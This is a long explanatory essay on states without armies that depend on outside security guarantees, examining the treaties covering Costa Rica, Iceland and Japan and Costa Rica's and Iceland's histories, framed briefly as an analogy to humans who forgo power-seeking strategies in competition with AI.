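# States without armies that rely on outside security guarantees

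## What it means to have no army and rely on a guarantor

Counts of sovereign states without an army range from twenty to thirty. Most are very small, and most live under the formal or tacit protection of a larger power. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. Iceland has no armed forces but belongs to NATO. Japan's constitution forbids an army, but the country has a large military under another name and an alliance with the United States. In all three cases, the question is whether a state can give up a means of power that its rivals keep and stay safe because someone stronger protects it.

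The question of relying on a guarantor has lately come up for people as well as states. As AI systems take on more work and more decisions, some people may refuse to delegate certain decisions to them, or refuse certain ways of gaining power, and accept that they will lose ground to less scrupulous competitors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can gain as much influence over the future as a similarly resourced unaligned AI by using analogous strategies. This assumption is hard to apply to these "restrained humans" because they have ruled out some of those strategies. One possible solution is a guardian, a more powerful agent that protects restrained humans from competitors and could be either an AI or people who command AI. Nobody has tried this, but states have tried something like it for more than seventy years, with written promises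 and a record of who kept them.

### Abolishing, never building, forbidding

Restraint here means a lasting decision not to hold a means of power that rivals hold, in this case an army. *Non-militarisation* (2015), a census by Christophe Barbey, a Geneva-based lawyer and peace campaigner, found 26 states without an army. Seven had abolished one: Monaco, Liechtenstein, Costa Rica, Dominica, Grenada, Panama and Haiti. Five of those seven abolished an army that had already been defeated or made useless. The other nineteen, including Iceland, became independent without an army and never created one. Barbey explains the imbalance by arguing that an army is very hard to get rid of once it exists.

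A legal ban is separate from having no army in practice, and the two often do not coincide. Costa Rica, Panama and Kiribati have constitutional bans, and Liechtenstein has one that holds only in peacetime. Iceland has no ban. Its constitution once obliged everyone able to carry arms to help defend the country, but Iceland repealed that clause in 1999 without replacing it. Japan has the most sweeping ban. Article 9 of its constitution renounces war and commits the country never to maintain "land, sea, and air forces, as well as other war potential". Yet Barbey leaves Japan off the list because it had the world's sixth-largest military budget in 2013.

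Even Costa Rica bans only a standing army. Article 12 abolishes the army "as a permanent institution" but allows military forces under a continental agreement or for national defence. Barbey takes this to mean that the government may only reinforce the police in an emergency, but the article's wording is plainly broader than that.

### Where a police force ends and an army begins

States without armies still have armed people in uniform. Costa Rica had about 9,800 police and coast guards in 2012, including a special unit of 60 to 80, and its coast guard vessels carry small cannons. Iceland had some 700 police, a special unit of 27, a coast guard of 130 and about a hundred people for peacekeeping abroad. Whether such forces amount to an army depends partly on how one defines an army.

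Barbey classifies a force as civilian if its members are civil servants under the police, or under the same ministry as the police, and as an army if they have a special status and usually a ministry of their own. Barbey settles on this administrative test after finding that neither purpose nor heavy weapons is enough to distinguish the two. A government can turn a riot squad or a border patrol towards external defence fairly quickly if it has the equipment, and coast guards need some heavy weapons to stop smugglers.

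This test gives clear answers, but some are odd. Mauritius counts as having no army, although its police include a special mobile force of 1,500, which is larger than the entire military of each of thirteen other countries. The Maldives acquired an army on 21 April 2006, when a new law moved about 3,000 members of the defence forces and coast guard, with the same weapons, from the police to a ministry of defence. For a study of protection, a more useful test is whether the force could hold off another state's military. A police force with a few patrol boats almost certainly could not, whichever ministry runs it.

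The totals differ because of disagreements of this kind. Gilsinan (2014), in *These 22 Countries Don't Have a Military*, took the figure of 22 from the CIA's World Factbook and noted that it depends on how one counts armies and countries. The political scientist Zoltan Barany (2026), in *States without Armies*, counts 21, about a ninth of the membership of the United Nations. Barbey's higher number includes the Cook Islands, Niue and the Vatican, which are not UN members, and Haiti, whose president at the time wanted to restore the army and had begun with a corps of 41 engineers and technicians.

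Size is a more important qualification. No country with less than 300 square kilometres of territory or fewer than 80,000 people has an army, and thirteen of Barbey's 26 fall below one of those thresholds. The smallest never had much of a choice. Niue has about 1,600 inhabitants, and the Vatican covers less than half a square kilometre. Only the other thirteen, including Costa Rica, Iceland, Panama and Mauritius, could realistically have had an army. The claim that "two dozen peaceful countries without armies" show restraint is safe therefore rests on about half that many countries.

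### What a protector may have promised

According to Barany, virtually all states without armies have some formal or informal security arrangement. A state that depends on another power to defend it against attack is a protected state, and the power that has promised to defend it is its guarantor. The promises described as "protection" differ greatly in strength.

A security guarantee is a promise to help defend a state if someone attacks it. France gave Monaco an unusually firm one in 2002, when it undertook to guarantee Monaco's territory on the same terms as its own. A security assurance is weaker: a promise to respect a state's borders, or to consult if someone threatens them, with no duty to fight. Andorra has assurances from France and Spain. If anyone violates or threatens its independence, the two have to hold consultations with each other and with the Andorran government about what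 measures might be necessary, and there the obligation stops. (The Budapest Memorandum of 1994, by which Ukraine obtained promises from Russia, Britain and the United States in return for giving up the nuclear weapons on its soil, also contained assurances.)

A neutral state declares that it will stay out of other states' wars and hopes they will leave it alone, but unlike a security guarantee, neutrality does not oblige anyone to help it. Liechtenstein has no defence agreement with Switzerland because such an agreement would breach the neutrality of both. During the two world wars, the Swiss built their defences along the Rhine, which left Liechtenstein outside them.

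A protectorate has given its protector control of its defence and usually much of its foreign policy. The Marshall Islands and Micronesia come close to this. Under their Compacts of Free Association, the United States has "full authority and responsibility" for their defence and an "obligation to defend" them as it defends its own citizens. Palau has a similar compact and must refrain from anything that the United States, after consulting Palau, judges incompatible with American responsibility for Palau's defence. Barbey still counts all three as independent because they entered the compacts freely and can leave them.

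Roughly speaking, states with firmer security guarantees tend to give their guarantor more control. Monaco, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia have some of the firmest promises in Barbey's collection, and all three gave their guarantor a large say in their affairs. Monaco, for example, undertook to exercise its sovereignty in line with France's fundamental interests. But giving up control does not always secure a firm promise. Palau gave up about as much as its neighbours, yet in an armed attack the United States is committed only to "take action to meet the danger" in accordance with its constitutional processes.

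Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on another state by threatening to respond on its behalf. Such a threat is harder to make believable than a threat to defend oneself, because the guarantor would be risking its own people for someone else's territory. Abandonment is the guarantor's failure to help when help is due. Entrapment means being drawn into the guarantor's conflicts because of the alliance. A protected state that hosts the guarantor's bases, for instance, may become a target in a war it had no part in starting. Guarantors also worry that a reckless ally will drag them into a fight, and this worry has influenced the terms of the treaties.

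### The promises to Costa Rica, Iceland and Japan

Costa Rica's security guarantee comes from the *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, or Rio Treaty, which the American republics concluded in 1947. It entered into force on 3 December 1948, according to the register of the Organization of American States (OAS). Iceland is covered by the *North Atlantic Treaty* of 1949 and, within its framework, by a bilateral defence agreement with the United States. The *Act giving legal effect to the Defence Agreement* (1951) gave that agreement force in Icelandic law. Japan's guarantee is in the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960), also with the United States.

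| | Rio Treaty | North Atlantic Treaty | US–Iceland agreement | US–Japan treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Armed attack by any state on an American state | Armed attack on a party in Europe or North America | None; it applies in peacetime too | Armed attack on either party in territory under Japan's administration |
| **Duty** | Each party assists "in meeting the attack" | Each party assists with "such action as it deems necessary" | The US "will make arrangements" for Iceland's defence; Iceland provides facilities | Each party "would act to meet the common danger" |
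| **Who decides** | Each party at first, then a two-thirds vote | Each party for itself | The US, with Iceland's consent on facilities and on the number and nationality of troops | Each party, under its own constitution |
| **Exit** | Two years after notice | One year after notice (possible since 1969) | NATO review, six months without agreement, then twelve months' notice | One year after notice (possible since 1970) |

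The Rio Treaty has the most elaborate procedure. Under Article 3, an attack on one American state counts as an attack on all, and each party must help. If the attacked state asks, each of the others may take whatever immediate measures it chooses. Their foreign ministers then meet and decide on joint measures by a two-thirds vote. These range from recalling ambassadors to cutting trade and communications to using armed force. The decision binds every party, except that under Article 20 no state has to use armed force without its consent. A two-thirds majority could therefore oblige a reluctant United States to stop trading with an aggressor, but not to send troops. This exception is a disadvantage for a country with no army, because it may need other states' troops to defend it.

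If the attacker is another American state, the most likely case for Costa Rica, Article 7 directs the other parties to call on both sides to stop fighting and restore the situation that existed before the conflict. If either side refuses, the ministers count that against it when they determine who the aggressor is, and neither side may vote. This favours a small state that only wants its old border back. It also means that the first collective response to an invasion may be an appeal to the victim as well as the invader.

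NATO's Article 5 is better known and sets out less procedure. It begins with the same idea, that an attack on one is an attack on all, but leaves each ally to judge what help is necessary, which may include armed force. No vote can bind an ally to a particular measure, and under Article 11 each ally carries out the treaty through its own constitutional processes. The wording is deliberately loose. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the United States drafted Article 5 carefully so that no aggressive European action could draw it into a war and so that it would not have to defend Europe's colonies. The wording that protects the guarantor in this way also allows an ally to send very little and still claim to have complied.

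Iceland's bilateral agreement makes up for some of this. The preamble states that Icelanders "cannot themselves adequately secure their own defenses", and Article I gives the United States a defense task, on NATO's behalf, that applies even when there is no attack. Iceland kept considerable control over how the Americans carry it out. The two governments must agree on which facilities are necessary and which nationalities may use them, and Iceland must approve the number of troops. This control allows Iceland to refuse troops, but nothing in the agreement lets it demand them.

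That gap mattered in 2006, when the United States withdrew its forces without leaving the agreement. The two governments amended the annexes "to reflect the redeployment", according to the text published by Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2006). Iceland still bases its policy on the agreement. In September 2025, the *Report of parliamentary consultative panel* (2025) named NATO membership and the 1951 agreement as the two main pillars of the country's defence.

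Japan's Article V is the most lopsided. It covers attacks on either party, but only in territory that Japan administers, so the United States has to act if someone attacks Osaka, while Japan has no duty to help defend California. The clause leaves open what "act" means. It doesn't mention armed force, and each party acts "in accordance with its constitutional provisions and processes". That phrase leaves room for an American president and Congress to disagree, and for Japan's own ban on war.

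In exchange, the United States received the use of bases in Japan under Article VI, both for Japan's security and for peace in the Far East. The second purpose creates a risk of entrapment, because American forces could fight a war elsewhere in Asia from Japanese soil. Notes that the two governments exchanged on the day of signature partly address this risk. Washington must consult Tokyo before it makes major changes to its deployments or equipment in Japan, or uses the bases for combat operations other than the defence of Japan under Article V. The notes give Japan no express veto. As with Iceland, the guarantor has the right to use the bases, but the treaty sets no minimum number of troops.

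Coverage also depends on who administers a territory, not who has sovereignty over it. In 1960 the United States still governed some southern islands over which Japan kept what both sides called residual sovereignty. Article V did not cover an attack there. In a separate minute, the two governments agreed to consult at once if the islands were attacked, and the United States stated that it "intends" to take the necessary measures.

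Both the guarantor and the protected state have the right to leave. If the United States formally withdrew, Costa Rica would have two years' warning, Iceland one year under NATO and about eighteen months under the bilateral agreement, and Japan one year. That might be long enough to look for another protector, but it is very little time to build an army from nothing. Japan is much better placed than the other two because it already has an army in all but name. A notice period doesn't help if the guarantor stays in the treaty but does too little, since none of the four texts names a court that could order it to do more.

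## Costa Rica: an army abolished in 1948

José Figueres won Costa Rica's civil war in April 1948 and then led the junta that governed the country. On 1 December he marked the abolition of the army by taking a sledgehammer to a wall of the Bellavista barracks in San José, and he gave the building to the education minister. Nine days later, armed men crossed the border from Nicaragua. Unlike most states without armies, Costa Rica had an army to abolish and a hostile neighbour with an army of its own. The two countries have clashed repeatedly since.

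### Why Figueres gave it up

The civil war began with a disputed presidential election in February 1948. Rafael Ángel Calderón Guardia, a former president, lost, but Congress, where his party had a majority, annulled the result. Figueres, a coffee farmer with political ambitions, rebelled on 12 March with the help of exiles from around the Caribbean and weapons from Guatemala. The war lasted 44 days.

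The army defeated in the 1948 civil war was weak. Truthdig's *The Persistent Myth of Costa Rica's Demilitarization*, an article critical of the country's peaceful reputation, puts it at 300 poorly trained and under-equipped soldiers by the end of the war. Muñoz (2014), in *Costa Rica*, dates the army's decline to two confrontations with the United States. General Federico Tinoco took power in 1917 and used the army against opponents, but Washington refused to recognise his government and sent a warship to the port of Limón. Tinoco left the country in 1919. Two years later Costa Rica and Panama sent troops to their disputed border, and the Americans made both sides withdraw. These interventions by Costa Rica's future guarantor removed most of the army's purpose, since it could no longer fight a neighbour or decide who governed, and the police gradually took over its work at home. A military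 agreement with the United States in 1940 added a mobile unit, but the unit had only 200 men and its job was to keep internal order.

Eguizábal's *Why Did Costa Rica Really Abolish Its Military?* attributes the decision to "politics, not pacifism", although the popular account is that Figueres chose schools and hospitals over weapons. According to QCostarica's *Costa Rica celebrates 76th anniversary of the abolition of the army* (2024), Figueres saw a chance to remove a potential political rival. Muñoz quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver's more general observation that states create armies because they fear other states and then come to fear the army.

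The rival army may have been Figueres's own wartime army, which by December was the official force. Its commander, the security minister Edgar Cardona, disliked the promises Figueres had made to his foreign allies, the Caribbean Legion. They expected help in overthrowing the region's dictators, beginning with Anastasio Somoza in Nicaragua. Adams (2018), in *Costa Rica*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, points instead to the old army, which remained mostly loyal to Calderón but had already lost the war.

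Figueres could not easily arm this force either. *A Farewell to Arms* (Abarca and Ramírez-Varas, 2025) reports that rebuilding the armed forces was a priority after the war, but the United States was reluctant to let him buy weapons until he guaranteed that the Legion's campaign was over. Muñoz adds that abolition deprived Washington and its possible allies inside Costa Rica of a pretext to intervene against Figueres's reforms. The timing also looks calculated, since on 3 December, two days after the ceremony, Costa Rica deposited the ratification that brought the Rio Treaty into force. Truthdig quotes the historian Carlos Cascante Segura, who sees little sense in a large army when "the one who will solve all problems is the United States".

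Muñoz calls the ceremony a symbolic act, and it disbanded nothing. Cardona still had an army in early April 1949, when he and a group of officers seized the artillery barracks and tried to overthrow Figueres. They failed because they had little political support and because Frank Marshall, a civil war commander who had kept some of his weapons, sided with the junta. Figueres dismissed the mutineers, and on 12 May he created a Civil Guard by decree, staffed mostly with trusted men from his wartime army. The view that he was removing a rival holds up well, though the dangerous rival was probably on his own side and he did not really remove it until five months after the ceremony.

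### What Article 12 forbids and allows

The 1949 constitution made the ban law, and Muñoz found that the constituent assembly agreed on it without controversy. Article 12 bans the army "as a permanent institution" and provides for "the necessary forces of police" to keep public order, in the Constitute Project's translation, *Costa Rica 1949 (rev. 2020)*. Military forces may be raised only under a continental agreement or for national defence. They must remain subordinate to the civil power, and their members may not deliberate or make political statements, alone or together.

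Other articles set out how to raise an army. Under Article 147, the president and ministers ask the Legislative Assembly to declare a state of national defence and to authorise them to recruit soldiers and "organize the army". That wording is further evidence against Barbey's narrow reading of Article 12. Article 121 gives the decision to the Assembly, and Article 124 lets it decide in a single session, without the two debates an ordinary law needs.

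The Assembly needs only a simple majority to recruit an army. Article 121 sets no special majority for this decision, so the default in Article 119 applies, which is more than half of the deputies present. Since two-thirds of the deputies make a quorum, a little over a third of the whole Assembly could in principle approve it. By contrast, suspending freedom of movement or assembly takes two-thirds of all deputies and lasts at most thirty days. None of the articles on national defence sets a deadline for disbanding the new force, and the only limit is Article 12's ban on a "permanent" army.

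The Assembly must also consent before foreign troops enter the country, so the United States, as guarantor, would need its approval to send soldiers.

This is a fairly weak legal restraint. A government with a working majority could raise an army within the constitution if it could point to a plausible threat. Costa Rica has gone more than seventy years without raising one, which must be mostly for political reasons or because its other means of protection were good enough.

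### December 1948: exiles and volunteers

The invaders of 10 December were mainly followers of Calderón who had fled to Nicaragua. Ugalde Quesada (2020), in *Caínes despiadados… Caínes invasores*, reports that nobody knows their exact number. Costa Rica's ambassador to the OAS estimated about 800 men of several nationalities with modern weapons. According to Davis (1948), in *The Ambassador in Costa Rica (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, Figueres gave the American ambassador the same figure and thought that only about 200 of the men could be Costa Ricans. The invaders took La Cruz, a small town about fifteen kilometres from the border with an airfield and hardly any police, and advanced no further than Santa Rosa.

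The junta called for volunteers and put civil war officers in charge of them. About 600 armed men assembled at the barracks that Figueres had just given away. University professors formed a platoon to patrol the capital. The Caribbean Legion offered to fight as a unit of 600, but Figueres would accept only individual volunteers and demanded that the Legion hand over its arms. He also asked Davis whether the United States would sell him 2,000 rifles and 200 machine guns. The US government replied that it had no surplus weapons to sell, though it would license private exports.

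On 11 December Costa Rica became the first country to invoke the Rio Treaty. Fenwick (1949), in *Application of the Treaty of Rio de Janeiro to the Controversy*, explains that it relied on Article 6 rather than the article on armed attack, and that Article 6 covers lesser aggression and other threats to peace and binds the parties only to measures they adopt together. At the OAS, according to the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives in the American Republics* (1948), the Costa Rican delegation accused Nicaragua of failing to stop the movement but expressly made no charge of aggression. This was a cautious choice, as most of the attackers were not Nicaraguan soldiers and Costa Rica was itself sheltering people who wanted to overthrow Somoza.

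The OAS Council sent a committee on 14 December and received its report within ten days. Adams, drawing on an earlier history, writes that the committee found that Nicaragua had directly aided the rebels, at least before 10 December. On 24 December the Council told both governments to stop all hostilities. It faulted Nicaragua for letting the plot develop on its soil, and Costa Rica for tolerating the Legion. It also sent military experts to check compliance. The two countries signed a treaty of friendship on 21 February 1949, agreeing to settle future disputes peacefully.

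Muñoz argues that even the criticism helped Figueres, because the OAS tacitly recognised the junta by dealing with it, and the demand to break up armed groups released him from his promises to the Legion.

The invasion is a poor test of life without an army, because Costa Rica still had one. Cardona led it north to meet the invaders while the OAS mission was at work. The OAS, as guarantor, supplied no troops or weapons of its own, so armed Costa Ricans held off the invaders for the first two weeks. The OAS then made it awkward for Somoza to keep helping the rebels. Its task would have been harder if the rebels had been close to the capital.

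### January 1955: four fighter planes

By the mid-1950s Costa Rica had a Civil Guard, and Figueres had returned to power as elected president. His feud with Somoza had worsened. In April 1954 Nicaraguan exiles carrying Costa Rican weapons crossed from Costa Rica into Nicaragua to assassinate Somoza, and some of the men Somoza captured named Figueres as the planner. Somoza massed troops on the border and trained Calderón's followers.

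The United States stepped in before any attack. A State Department memorandum (1954) records that in July the United States told the governments concerned that it would carry out its Rio Treaty obligations if Costa Rica were attacked, and sent five military transport planes on a tour of Central America. This extended deterrence seems to have worked in part, since the later plan avoided an open invasion. According to Adams, Somoza designed the plan to look like a domestic revolt so that the OAS would stay out. Figueres told an American diplomat that if an uprising occurred, he would immediately declare war on Nicaragua to force the OAS to act, the kind of behaviour guarantors fear from an ally.

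Teodoro Picado Jr., a recent West Point graduate and the son of the president whom Figueres had toppled in 1948, led the attack in January 1955. The rebels captured a northern town, and their aircraft strafed several places, including San José. Costa Rica sent the Civil Guard and many volunteers to fight, while Boy Scouts directed traffic in the capital. Costa Rica had bought 3,500 rifles and 500 submachine guns from American sources before the attack, but it had no weapons that could counter the rebels' planes.

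The OAS sent investigators and unarmed observation flights, which confirmed that the attack had outside help. On 14 January Figueres and his ministers urgently asked to buy four P-51 Mustang fighters. Woodward, in *Telegram From the Ambassador in Costa Rica*, reported that they thought destroying the attackers' aircraft and equipment might demoralise the attackers and spare lives on the ground. A rebel plane then buzzed an OAS observer aircraft and bombed the town of Liberia. Within hours, the OAS Council met at two in the morning and voted to ask the United States to sell the fighters, according to Time's *Costa Rica*. The planes left Texas on 16 January. A Costa Rican official understood the price to be a dollar each, according to Oregon Daily Emerald's *Costa Rica Buys US Planes for $1* (1955).

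American pilots gave the Costa Ricans a crash course, and the first sortie took place the next day. Within about a week, the rebel aircraft had returned to Nicaragua and some 250 fighters had surrendered to the authorities there. In *The Press' "Violation" of Nicaragua* (1955), the Nicaraguan leader complains that Washington had put "dangerous toys in the hands of a crazy boy".

This is the clearest success of the guarantee in Costa Rica's history, and it did not require any American soldiers to fight. Help arrived within days of the request because the OAS already had witnesses there and the rebels had insulted them. But the opponent was weak. Time's *Costa Rica Attack That Failed* judged the rebels inept and found that they had badly misjudged their own strength. Four fighter planes and a few thousand volunteers would have been much less effective against the full Nicaraguan National Guard.

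Abarca and Ramírez-Varas, whose main subject is the effect of abolition on economic growth, give more credit to the absence of an army than to the OAS. Figueres's opponents at home included rich businessmen who wanted him gone. In most of Latin America they would have turned to the generals, but Costa Rica had none, so they had to seek help from Somoza. That foreign help entitled Figueres to call on the OAS. The argument is persuasive for 1955 but fits 1949 less well, because Cardona had soldiers then and still failed.

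In June 1959, more than 400 fighters, mostly Nicaraguan exiles, flew from Costa Rica into Nicaragua, and this time Nicaragua appealed to the OAS. The members disliked the Somoza dictatorship but voted seventeen to two to intervene under the treaty, and a committee traced the attack to Costa Rica. Because the treaty promised to defend every American state, it also protected the government that Costa Ricans most wanted to see fall.

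### The 1980s: a danger that the guarantor helped to create

The guarantee was less useful the next time. In September 1978 Nicaraguan aircraft bombed a pickup truck carrying students and professors inside Costa Rica, and two more air attacks followed that December. Muñoz records that the OAS did not respond to the border attacks at the end of the decade. Costa Rica pulled back from the frontier and asked friendly governments for help. It also fought back indirectly by letting the Sandinistas, the rebels who overthrew Nicaragua's Somoza dynasty in 1979, shelter on its territory. A Costa Rican congressional report of 1981 found that the country had delivered about a million pounds of arms and munitions to them.

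The United States was arming the contras, guerrillas who opposed Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and pressed Costa Rica to let them operate along its northern border. Costa Rica gave way because it was in a debt crisis and needed American aid. By 1981 up to 300 contras were camped along the border and raiding into Nicaragua.

The Nicaraguan army struck back across the border. A day of shooting on 28 September 1983 killed three Nicaraguan border officials. In 1984 Nicaraguan forces fired on Costa Rican guards in February, April and May, and strafed and rocketed two border towns. The worst clash came on 31 May 1985 at Las Crucitas, where two Civil Guards died and ten were wounded.

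President Luis Alberto Monge had declared the country's perpetual, active and unarmed neutrality in 1983. Many people thought the declaration absurd, since the contra camps were still there and Monge ignored most of what they did. Muñoz is more sympathetic, and argues that Monge was willing to give up some sovereignty in return for aid, but not to risk an open war between the United States and Nicaragua with Costa Rica in the middle. On this reading, the declaration was a deliberate attempt to rule out such a war and avoid entrapment by his own guarantor.

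It did not stop the shooting. The change came after Óscar Arias narrowly won the 1986 election against a candidate Washington preferred. Arias turned against the contra presence and proposed a regional peace plan, which the Central American presidents signed at Esquipulas in 1987. The Iran-contra scandal helped by discrediting President Reagan's policy in the region. The Sandinistas lost an election in 1990, and the war ended.

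The war seems to have stayed on the border because Nicaragua was targeting the contras and had no evident wish to conquer Costa Rica. Costa Rica's police were too weak to have deterred the Nicaraguan army. The American alliance probably helped discourage a larger attack, which would have given Reagan an excuse to invade Nicaragua. But the United States had largely created the risk it was protecting Costa Rica from, because without American pressure there would have been far fewer contras there to attack.

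### Isla Calero: soldiers against a court

In late 2010 Nicaraguan soldiers set up a post on the northern tip of Isla Calero, at the mouth of the San Juan River, and began digging a channel to the Caribbean. Costa Rica called this an invasion and sent armed police to the area. It then sued Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice.

The International Court of Justice could hear the case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua because both had accepted the Pact of Bogotá, a 1948 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes. They had also promised to honour it in their friendship agreement of February 1949. On 8 March 2011 the court ordered both countries to keep soldiers, police and civilians out of the disputed area, except for Costa Rican environmental staff. Nicaragua later dug two more channels there. On 22 November 2013 the court ordered it to stop dredging, fill in a trench on the beach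 and withdraw its personnel.

On 16 December 2015 the court held that the territory belonged to Costa Rica and that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rican sovereignty by digging the three channels and stationing troops there. It also found that Nicaragua had breached the 2011 order, and it faulted Costa Rica for building a road along the river without assessing the environmental effects. On 2 February 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay $378,890.59 in compensation, a small fraction of what Costa Rica had claimed.

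Adams notes that Nicaragua accepted the ruling and withdrew its troops without violence. Legal action helped Costa Rica more here than in any of the earlier disputes, and no guarantor had to send anything. But the judgment came five years after the landing, and Nicaragua disobeyed the court's first order in the meantime. The stakes were also low enough for a court with no soldiers to settle the dispute. Nicaragua wanted a channel across a strip of wetland it claimed, and could give that up without losing much. A government trying to install its allies in San José would have had much less reason to wait for the judges or obey them.

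The landing still frightened people. According to Adams, the government afterwards asked the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber to broaden the criteria for mobilising forces under Article 12.

### Did the police become an army?

The British historian John Keegan called the abolition "an amiable deception", because Costa Rica had only cut its armed force to the minimum needed to hold off Nicaragua. Truthdig is harsher, citing a 1950 CIA report that found the new public force performed both military and police functions. It argues that the force's main task was to protect the political order from anyone the government considered subversive. Many Latin American armies had the same task.

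The critics' best evidence comes from the 1980s. Between 1981 and 1988 the United States gave more than $30 million in military aid under the name of security assistance, plus $1 million for training the Civil and Rural Guards. American teams trained 1,200 members of the security forces in Costa Rica, and another 300 trained in Panama and at Fort Benning, Georgia. The police doubled in size during the decade, reports of human rights violations rose, and Costa Ricans began to talk of a "secret army". Monge's government asked Washington for 4,000 M-16 rifles, 200 grenade launchers, 120 machine guns and 24 mortars. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, had already advised Costa Rica to establish an army, but it declined.

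Adams defends the police on the grounds that the police law lists preventing violations of the country's territory among their duties, and that a small force guarding a border needs modern weapons. He calls the charge of a secret army unfounded because neither the size of the force nor its firepower beyond small arms increased greatly. This is hard to reconcile with his own account, which reports the doubling and the request for mortars and elsewhere calls the changes of the 1980s clear signs of remilitarisation.

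The critics are right about the weapons, the training and who paid for them. The reply is stronger on what the force could do. Even after it doubled, nobody thought it could defeat the Nicaraguan army. It also has not behaved like the region's armies at home. Abarca and Ramírez-Varas count no dictatorship or armed seizure of power since abolition. If Costa Rica gave up its army to stop soldiers from choosing governments, the policy worked, even though the force had ordered mortars.

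### Drug violence and the new government

The current argument is about gangs. The Council on Hemispheric Affairs' *Costa Rica* observed during the Isla Calero dispute that the country faced Mexican drug cartels as well as Nicaraguan soldiers. A treaty against armed attack and a court in The Hague are little help against a cartel. Truthdig gives a homicide rate of 11.5 per 100,000 people in 2015, nearly double that of 2000, and a record 12.6 in 2022. Killings then rose by 41 per cent in the first hundred days of 2023, to about one every ten hours. At that pace, about 880 people would be killed in a full year, or more than 16 per 100,000.

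Governments have responded with more military methods. In 2015 Costa Rica created a heavily armed police unit, the Fuerza Especial Operativa, to fight organised crime. More recently it has expanded its forces with money and guidance from the United States and cooperation from Colombia. A senior officer told Truthdig that a police officer today "requires military skills" to work in the mountains and at sea. In January 2023 the security minister, Jorge Torres, praised the state of emergency in El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele has suspended rights and jailed huge numbers of suspected gang members.

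Laura Fernández, who became president in May 2026, has moved further in this direction. She campaigned on suspending some rights in the most violent districts and building a high-security prison like Bukele's. As president, she ordered lie-detector tests for top officials involved in her new security strategy. The Tico Times' *No Army in Costa Rica* covers this measure and includes interviews with old soldiers. One of them, Carlos Alberto Ramirez, who fought in 1955, said that living with an army means "fear of being killed for thinking differently".

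The dispute is now less about whether to restore the army than about how far the police may go without one. The constitution sets stricter limits on this than on raising troops. To suspend rights as Bukele has, Fernández would need the approval of two-thirds of all deputies, and she would have to seek it again every thirty days.

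## Iceland: a NATO member that never built an army

Iceland had no army before it gained a security guarantee and has had none since. Britain occupied it in May 1940, when it was neutral and no country had promised to defend it. Iceland joined NATO in 1949, and nobody has invaded it since. This contrast suggests that the guarantee made the difference but does not prove it.

### The occupation of 1940

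In 1918 Denmark recognised Iceland as a sovereign kingdom under the Danish king, in an act that also declared Iceland permanently neutral. Danish diplomats continued to handle its foreign affairs. Germany's invasion of Denmark on 9 April 1940 cut Iceland off from the king and the diplomats, so its parliament, the Althing, took over their functions. Britain offered to help defend the island if Iceland joined the war as an ally. Iceland declined to preserve its neutrality.

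On 10 May 1940 Britain landed 746 marines in Reykjavík without permission. It feared that Germany would take Iceland next and use it against Atlantic shipping. Nobody resisted, but Iceland's government protested formally. The prime minister, Hermann Jónasson, asked Icelanders to treat the soldiers as guests. Britain promised to leave when the war ended and to stay out of Iceland's internal affairs. American troops began to replace the British in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war, under an agreement that Iceland had accepted with some reluctance.

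Britain's occupation of Iceland in 1940 is good evidence against relying on neutrality alone, but it provides little evidence about whether an army would have helped. Denmark and Norway both had armies, and Germany conquered them that spring, Denmark within hours and Norway after two months of fighting. Iceland, with about 120,000 people, could not have raised a force able to stop either Germany or Britain.

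Iceland's peace since 1949 doesn't prove that NATO's guarantee worked, either. Britain invaded Iceland during a world war, and no war of that kind has reached the North Atlantic since. NATO may be part of the reason, but that would be the effect of the whole alliance, including its nuclear weapons, and not of its promise to Iceland in particular.

Britain and the United States both garrisoned Iceland during the war, and both became its allies in 1949. The countries most likely to seize Iceland in an emergency had therefore promised to protect it. Foreign troops were also stationed there for most of the next half-century, but they now needed Iceland's permission.

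### The terms of 1949 and 1951

In 1945 the United States asked for a long lease on three bases, and Iceland refused. A compromise the next year let American civilian contractors run the airfield at Keflavík, and the last wartime troops left in 1947.

Before NATO was founded, three Icelandic ministers flew to Washington to find out what membership would require of a country with no army. They returned in March 1949 with an understanding on four points: in a war, Iceland would offer facilities like those the Allies had used in the Second World War; the other members recognised Iceland's special position; they accepted that it had no army and did not intend to create one; and nobody would station foreign troops or build bases there in peacetime.

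The Althing approved NATO membership on 30 March 1949 by 37 votes to 13, with two abstentions, after rejecting a demand for a referendum. Opponents mostly feared that the treaty would bring foreign soldiers back. Thousands of people had gathered in the square outside, and opponents threw stones through the parliament's windows. The police, with volunteers who supported the treaty, drove the crowd back with truncheons and tear gas. Icelandic police did not use tear gas on a crowd again until 2009.

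After the Korean War broke out in 1950, Iceland's government decided that an undefended island was too easy a target. It signed a defence agreement with the United States on 5 May 1951, setting aside a two-year-old understanding that no foreign forces would be stationed in Iceland in peacetime. American troops landed two days later. Ministers had sounded out members of every party except the Socialists, but the Althing did not vote on the agreement until after the troops had arrived.

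The American base at Keflavík divided Icelandic politics for the next half-century. According to *Centring Security in a Peripheral State* (Ómarsdóttir and Hauksdóttir, 2026), the centre, the right and the social democrats generally supported it, while the left-wing People's Alliance opposed both the base and American influence on Icelandic society. In March 1956 the Althing called for the Americans to leave, and a left-leaning coalition took office that summer intending to carry this out. It dropped the demand in November, after the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising. But Washington had learned that an Icelandic majority might close the base, which gave later Icelandic governments bargaining power.

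### The Cod Wars

Iceland used this bargaining power against Britain. Fish made up most of its exports, and British trawlers had worked close to its coast for decades. In 1952 Iceland widened its exclusive fishing zone from three to four nautical miles and closed its bays to foreign trawlers. British ports retaliated by refusing Icelandic fish, but the Soviet Union bought much of it. The boycott ended in 1956 with the new limit intact. By then Iceland's allies had begun to worry about how much it depended on Soviet trade.

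The first Cod War began on 1 September 1958, when Iceland extended its fishing limit to twelve miles. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers inside the new zone. On the second day, Icelandic coast guards boarded the trawler *Northern Foam*. Sailors from a British frigate removed them, held them on the frigate for more than a week and then put them in a rowing boat near Keflavík. Icelandic ministers hinted that the country might leave NATO if an ally's navy kept operating in its waters.

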